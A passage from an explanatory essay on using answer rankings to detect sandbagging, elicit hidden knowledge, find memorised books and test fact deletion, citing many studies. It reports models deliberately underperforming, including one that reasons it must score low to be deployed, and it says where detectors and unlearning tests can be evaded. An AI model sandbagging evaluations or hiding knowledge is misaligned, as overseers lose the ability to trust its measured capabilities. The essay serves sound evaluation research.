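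The result is weak evidence about whether below-chance scores can reveal a sandbagging model, because a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have scored at chance, as a much weaker model would, and passed as ignorant. In some subjects, the models also knew too few answers for the test to work well. Llama got 27.4% of the physics questions right when answering honestly, which is what a model would score if it knew 19% of the answers and guessed the rest. If it avoided every answer it knew and still guessed the rest, it would score 8.1%, which is above the 5.8% cutoff. By this calculation, psychology and economics were the only subjects in which any model had a realistic chance of scoring low enough.

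Models can score lower when the instruction is more specific. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% in economics, and Phi's fell to 3.0% in economics and psychology. Llama's stayed above 10% in every subject. Cacioli concludes that Qwen and Phi can avoid right answers, but an instruction to underperform doesn't make them do so.

The evidence for this ability is real but narrower than the paper suggests. Cacioli writes that the scores of Qwen and Phi under this instruction would pass the corrected test. With about 167 questions per subject, only four of the eight scores would pass, and Qwen's 12.0% in law is above chance. The scores do show that the bottom of a ranking holds information. A model that knew and avoided half of the right answers, and guessed blindly on the other questions, would score 5%, twice Qwen's score in economics.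 But the scores don't show that the models knew the right answers, since they could have been picking options that were obviously wrong.

### Shuffling the options

Llama might have preferred E and F because the questions' most tempting wrong answers happened to be in those positions. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), tested this by shifting the options a random number of places, with those at the end wrapping around to the start. The models answered the same 2,000 questions in the original and shifted orders.

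| Llama's answers when told to underperform | Original order | After moving the options |
|---|---|---|
| E | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| F | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| G | 12.1% | 12.8% |

Llama still preferred the same letters when the answer options were reordered, so the questions had not caused the preference. Results for individual questions were less clear. Llama chose the same letter in both orders for 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for calling the strategy letter-based. It chose the same content for 19.7%, and both letter and content changed for the rest.

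That standard was hard to meet. If Llama had ignored the content and picked letters at random in the proportions shown in the table, the two letters would have matched only about 31% of the time, and the content about 8% of the time. The content actually matched 19.7% of the time, which suggests that Llama's choices still depended somewhat on what the options said.

The accuracy figures support this. Llama chose E 72.1% of the time when the right answer was there and about 47% of the time when it was elsewhere, judging by its overall rate of choosing E. A strict habit of choosing E would have made these two rates equal and left the ranking uninformative. Llama's habit was looser, and some of its knowledge, or at least its ability to make an educated guess, still affected its answers. Its accuracy was only 4.3% when the right answer was at A, which might look like deliberate avoidance if considered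 alone.

Cacioli proposes using the spread of letters to detect this kind of sandbagging. The measure is normalised entropy, where p(i) is the share of answers that use letter i:

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i) / ln 10

H is 1 if the model chooses all ten answer letters equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Llama's H fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when the model was told to underperform. H can be computed without access to the model's internals or the right answers, but Cacioli doesn't know how often other unusual prompts would cause a similar fall. The measure has worked on only one model, and it would miss sandbagging by a model that chose its wrong answers by their content rather than their letter.

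### Patterns across questions

Even when a score is near chance, the order of right and wrong answers can be suspicious. People who try to look random tend to switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Orthey and colleagues asked 73 people to fake red-green color blindness over 100 trials and compared them with simulated guessers. In the standard version of the test, a faker switched more often than a guesser in roughly 69% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In a version that varied how strong the colors looked, the figure was 58%, which could have been luck.

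For models, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for a different pattern: failing easy questions while passing hard ones. Item response theory gives each model m an ability θ and each question j a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models:

P(m passes j) = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))

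The function σ turns any number into a probability, as in contrast-consistent search. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and two questions each have a discrimination of 1, but one has a difficulty of −2 and the other a difficulty of 3. The model should pass the easy one about 95% of the time and the hard one about 12% of the time, so the chance that it fails the easy one and passes the hard one is about 0.6%. One such pair of responses could happen by chance, but a score that combines all the questions can show that a whole set of responses is improbable for a model of that ability.

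The researchers estimated the difficulties from the responses of up to 192 models to eight safety tests. They then told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, and tested them on HarmBench, where refusing a harmful request counts as the right response. These models were therefore sandbagging by looking safer than they normally are, not by giving wrong answers to hide knowledge.

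The researchers set the alarm to go off for 10% of normal models. It caught 90% of cases in which the model was extra cautious only on its weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase switched on the caution. It caught only 35% of cases in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like a normal one that is more cautious. A second check, which compared the model's ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of these cases. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each type, though each type had only about 31 cases.

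The second check needs a history of the model from before it began sandbagging, which an evaluator may not have for a new model. False alarms are also a problem if sandbagging is rare. If 5% of models sandbag, and the checks catch 95% of them but wrongly flag 10% of the others, only a third of the flagged models would be sandbagging. The real proportion could be lower, since a second check can only add to the false alarms from the first.

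### Auditing models trained to sandbag

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether sandbagging could be detected. One team trained five models. Two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The other three performed normally but had odd features, such as a habit of using double negatives. A second team then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

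The second team used transcripts, different prompts and probes for deception, and classified one of the five models correctly. It rated all three normal models as more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and the only model it recommended deploying was one of the sandbagging models. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying the sandbagging models. Training on a single worked example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them during the contest. The same training also improved some of the normal models, so an improvement after training shows that a model could do better, but not that it had been holding back on purpose.

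Rankings might not have helped the second team. Both sandbagging models had learned to imitate a smaller model, and their wrong answers closely resembled its honest ones. If they also imitated its probabilities for the other options, a near miss would reflect what the smaller model knew.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, tried to restore performance by editing hidden states. They made 48 sandbagging versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four methods, and tested them on easy science questions. For each version, they found the average difference between its hidden states when it was sandbagging and when it was answering honestly. They then changed the state along that one direction to its honest value, at a single layer, and measured:

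recovery = (accuracy after the edit − sandbagging accuracy) / (honest accuracy − sandbagging accuracy)

For three of the four methods, the edit recovered a median of 96% of the score lost to sandbagging. That would raise a model from 20% to 87% if its honest score were 90%. Recovery was at least 70% in 28 of the 33 versions. For the fourth method, which changes the hidden states across many layers, the edit failed in all 15 versions. Inserting the model's own stored processing of the password instead restored those versions completely.

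These recoveries are better evidence of knowledge than those from a first-token cue, because Tan and colleagues calculated the edit from 40 other questions, so it couldn't contain the answers to the test. But both interventions need a record of the model behaving honestly, and an evaluator who has that record can already see that the model is underperforming.

### From instructed models to others

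All these models underperformed because researchers had told or trained them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI, describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a model to answer certain questions wrongly. The model answered them correctly without that instruction, so it had the knowledge. But because it was following an instruction, its wrong answers are not evidence that it would underperform for reasons of its own.

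Another experiment in the same critique comes closer to that. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the questions right. It scored lower than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers supplied the goal and the threat, but the model worked out how to respond on its own. A model in this position has no reason to score below chance, because any score up to 50% is low enough.

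It isn't clear whether models that sandbag without instructions would be easier or harder to catch than models told to do so. Taylor and colleagues note that an uninstructed model could give itself away by reasoning about its strategy in writing, which their instructed models had no need to do. But it might also adapt when evaluators try to restore its performance. Detection rates from instructed models could therefore be too high or too low for uninstructed ones, so they can't serve as estimates. Cacioli suggests that more capable models may choose wrong answers by their content, which would make below-chance scores more likely and a preference for one letter less likely.

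### What a claim of sandbagging needs

A score clearly below chance can have innocent causes. Steffens and colleagues mention faulty equipment, misunderstood instructions and a tired child whose score fell below the guessing range. For a language model, an answer key with the letters in the wrong order could have the same effect.

Suppose a model names the capitals of 45 of the 50 US states in an ordinary conversation, but only 20 when the prompt warns that a high score will delay its release. The model can therefore name at least 25 capitals that it left out. The warning may not be the cause, because any unfamiliar text in a prompt can lower accuracy. The researcher should also test the model with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and with a warning that a low score will delay the release. If only the original warning lowers the score, the model is responding to the incentive.

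The ranking adds a little to the evidence from the contrast between prompts. If the right capital ranks second in 15 of the 25 new errors, and a shuffled-answer control produces only three such cases, the model had information about the answers when it got them wrong. If the right capital ranks last far more often than in the control, avoidance becomes more likely than a recall failure. Without the contrast between prompts, though, all 15 near misses could be recall failures.

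Evidence of intent has to come from outside the ranking, such as written reasoning that mentions the need to score low, or training records showing that the model was rewarded for failing. Both can be missing when a model sandbags, and written reasoning may not reflect what caused the answer. The best available evidence is then a pattern that follows the incentive across many tests, but that pattern could still come from a habit learned in training rather than a plan.

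## When does rank evidence help to elicit knowledge nobody can check?

If a model ranks "Olympia" second among its answers, you can recognize this as a near miss only if you already know that Olympia is Washington's capital. Without an answer key, you know only that the model gave Olympia the second-highest probability.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and ranks the right answer second in 30% of its errors. Someone who always took the second-ranked answer would be right only 12% of the time. If p is the chance that the top answer is right, and the 30% holds throughout, switching to the second answer helps only when:

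0.3 × (1 − p) > p

This requires p to be below 23%, so without an answer key, near misses can improve answers only where other evidence already shows that the top answer is very probably wrong.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Anyone can look up a state capital, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers questions whose answers people can't check. It imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the predicted video would look fine. To predict that video accurately, the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, and the problem is to get this information out.

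The obvious method is to train a "reporter", which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on situations they fully understand and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. But a direct translator, which turns the predictor's conclusions into answers, would do as well in training as a human simulator, which predicts what a person would say after watching the video.

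| Is the diamond still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe, and the video shows it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | No | Yes |

Only the last row separates them, and people can't supply training answers for it because they would be fooled too. If people mislabel some training examples, training even favors the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

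A language model's output ranking is similarly ambiguous. A model trained to predict text estimates what people would write. If 62% of writers would name Seattle as Washington's capital and 28% would name Olympia, a perfect predictor of their text would give those probabilities whether or not it had stored the correct answer. Olympia's second place would then reflect a minority opinion among writers. On a question that nearly everyone gets wrong, the correct answer might rank far down.

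### Models trained to answer wrongly

Researchers can study this problem with questions whose answers they know but withhold from the method they are testing. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight models on each of 12 sets of two-option questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. For questions about capitals, Bob's rule was to accept a region's largest city as its capital, which would make Seattle the capital of Washington.

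The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured success by how much of the gap between wrong and right answers a probe closed:

gap recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, an AUC of 0.53, comes from a probe that follows Bob's rule, and the ceiling, 0.87, comes from one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap without seeing a correct answer to any of Bob's questions.

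The researchers could also choose a layer without those answers. Probes in the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over chance, on questions like those it had trained on, was at least 95% of the best at any layer.

Contrast-consistent search, which needs labels only to decide which side is "true", recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions. Adding the unlabelled hard questions made it worse here, although being able to use them was supposed to be its advantage.

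These results are good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, but they don't show that the probes are direct translators. Alice was always right, so a probe that detected what Alice would say would score as well as one that detected the truth. Telling the two probes apart would require questions that Alice gets wrong and the model gets right.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector for unusual patterns in the probes' scores, treating only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behavior. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. Outside evidence like this could justify distrusting a top-ranked answer, although Bob's rule sometimes gives the right one.

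### Secret words

A secret word is harder to recover than a yes-or-no answer because there are many candidates. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gave hints about one common noun but never said it or confirmed a correct guess. The training data did not contain the word, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

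The researchers made a shortlist by applying the logit lens at layer 32 to every position in the model's reply. They averaged each token's probability over those positions, removed the words the model had written, and kept the top one or five. They had picked layer 32 because secret words often appeared there, so choosing the layer required knowing some secret words, although ranking the tokens did not.

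The table compares this with other methods. The middle column gives the share of models whose secret each method found with at least one of ten prompts.

| Method | Found with at least one of ten prompts | Average success per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" | 15% | 2% |
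| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35% |

The lens scored 75% with up to 50 guesses (five per prompt), while the methods above it had ten. Its score is still far above chance, because the secrets came from a list of 1,000 nouns and 50 random guesses from that list would succeed 5% of the time.

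But chance is too low a base rate, because the hints point to the word. The other model found 95% of the secrets from the hints alone. The lens could also have picked up the word from the hints, even in a model with no secret.

The team addressed this in a second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), by reading the lens at the markers that open the model's reply, before the model had written any hint. They gave the top 100 tokens to a small "auditor" model, which guessed the secret more often than it did from the conversation alone. Tokens from the original Gemma, which had no secret, didn't help, so the ranking contained information that came from the secret-word training.

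However, every method largely failed on these models when the prompt was a direct demand for the word. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse such a request without retrieving its secret, so there may be little for a lens to detect. They also report that the lens looked unrealistically effective in an earlier draft because the models had been trained only on the game. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. The first study's models seem to have been trained without such a mixture, so its 75% may be inflated.

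The second study also tested models that concealed the user's gender. Writing the opening of the model's reply for it revealed the gender more than 90% of the time. But in preliminary tests, success rates for ten different openings ranged from 45% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers could pick the best opening because they knew the secrets. Someone auditing a model with an unknown secret would have to hope that the same opening worked again.

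Later methods have improved on the lens. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The trained model beat the lens on every kind of secret in the second study. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups similar hidden states and looks for groups that a secret-keeping model's states fall into more often than the original model's do. The top four tokens from each of the top two groups included the secret for 13 of 21 models.

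A ranking can also reveal the topic of a hidden word without revealing the word itself. *Diff Mining* (2026) ranks tokens by how much training raised their logits. For a model hiding the word "smile", the top tokens included "selfies", "photographs" and "emojis". A person might guess the word from that list, but a test that only checked for "smile" near the top would miss it.

### Long passages

Rank and probability are much stronger evidence when the answer is long. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the models would reproduce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.001.

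For a one-token answer, 0.001 would mean very little. For 50 tokens it is enormous, because the probabilities multiply:

| Typical probability per token | Probability of 50 exact tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 in 128,000 (random tokens) | about 10⁻²⁵⁵ |
| 30% | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 50% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 70% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 87% | 0.001 |

A model that has learned English but not the book can often narrow the next word to a few options. To give a 50-word passage from the book a probability of 0.001, it would have to give each of the author's words a probability of about 87% on average.

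The same result implies that the author's wording ranks among the 1,000 most probable passages. Cooper and colleagues allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which leaves about 10⁸⁰ possible passages. The author's wording has a probability of at least 0.001, and because probabilities sum to 1, at most 1,000 passages can be that probable.

To measure the base rate, the researchers also tested Llama 3.1 models on books published after the models' training data ended. In one novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of about 62,000 overlapping passages reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of the threshold. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, passed the threshold in only four places in another book. These included lines from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech, which the model had probably memorised from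 other sources.

Because the base rate is so low, one passage above the threshold is strong evidence that the model stored the text. In Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but only 0.12% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. The model could reproduce nearly all of the Harry Potter book from its first few words.

A low probability for the exact text is weaker evidence that the model didn't store a passage, because the model may reproduce it with a small change, such as a different comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example where the exact text had a probability of zero, but versions within five small edits of it had a combined probability of 0.86. When a commercial model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can test it by getting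 it to write the text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) obtained substantial amounts of the same Harry Potter book from four such models, although GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter.

### Deleted facts

Rankings can also test whether a developer has removed a fact, such as someone's address, from a model. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) counts a fact as incompletely deleted if an attacker can get it onto a list of B candidates. A thief could try every candidate password, and a harasser could write to every candidate address. The person might also object to their address being on the list at all.

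The researchers edited GPT-J to suppress each of 587 facts it knew, all with one-token answers. They then used the logit lens to find the tokens whose probability rose most from one layer to the next. A list of 20 such tokens included the deleted answer 38% of the time, and a single guess was right 18% of the time. Sampling answers to reworded questions, which requires no access to the model's internals, succeeded 29% of the time with 20 candidates.

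Whether the model remembered an address or guessed it makes no difference to the person whose address is on the list, but it matters for judging whether the deletion worked. GPT-J might list the right answer among 20 candidates without having learned it. The correction used for shuffled answers would reduce the 38% to 11% if guessing succeeded 30% of the time, and to 35% if it succeeded 5% of the time.

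Patil and colleagues report no such control, but they could have run a rough one. They set aside the 66% of eligible questions in the dataset that GPT-J had failed to answer. Running the same attack on those questions would show how often the lens lists an answer that the model can't give, although some of those cases would be recall failures.

An answer's absence from the list doesn't prove it was deleted either. When the researchers edited GPT-J to flatten the lens's probabilities as well, the lens attacks succeeded only about 2% of the time, but rewording the question still worked 28% of the time.

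Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models invented facts and used several methods to delete some of them. They then added the missing control by comparing the deleted facts with similar ones that the models had never seen. For each fact, they measured how far the answer's probability had moved from its level in the original model. If the deleted facts were still systematically easier for the model than the unseen ones, it had kept some knowledge of them.

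The test needs enough never-seen facts to produce a significant result. With four deleted and four never-seen facts, the clearest possible result, in which every deleted fact is easier than every never-seen one, would occur by chance once in C(8, 4) = 70 tests. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 edited models at a time, so they needed a result rarer than 1 in 400, and the test with four never-seen facts could not reject any of their 820 edited models. With 16 never-seen facts, the clearest result has a chance of 1 in C(20, 4) = 4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820.

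In all 45 cases, the test also correctly rejected the model that still had all its facts, and in 44 it accepted a model trained without them. But someone who wants to hide a fact can defeat the test. In 12 of the 45 cases, subtracting 10 from the logits of the deleted answers was enough to pass all of the study's output-based tests.

Deletion can also leave a trace by pushing an answer too low. In *Compared to What?* (2026), a version of GPT-2 that had never learned where certain people lived gave the right city a probability of roughly 1 in 8,000. A version that had learned the cities and then had them removed by a common deletion method gave it less than 1 in 100 trillion. Part of the drop was general damage, because the method also lowered the probability of correct answers about people no model had learned about. The rest suggests that the model once had the fact, since never learning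 someone's city would not push that city below all the others. Detecting this requires both the answer itself and a matching model that never learned the fact.

### When a shortlist is worth having

A shortlist can be useful without being evidence of knowledge if each candidate is easy to check. Looking up five possible capitals of Washington State takes a minute, and it doesn't matter whether the model remembered Olympia or guessed it. The same is true of programs that a computer can test or proofs that it can verify.

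Cywiński and colleagues defend their shortlists in the first secret-word study by pointing out that people can often check a few candidates by hand. This would be difficult with their own models, which never confirm a correct guess. An auditor would have to judge which word best fits the hints, and a second model could do that without the lens.

In the diamond example, a shortlist doesn't help. The only answers are "yes" and "no", so a list of both always includes the truth, and watching the video can't show which one is right. A ranking from the predictor's hidden states could still help to decide when to use a more thorough check that can't be run often. If a guard can open the vault only once a day, the best time is when a probe gives "no" a high score and the video shows the diamond in its place.
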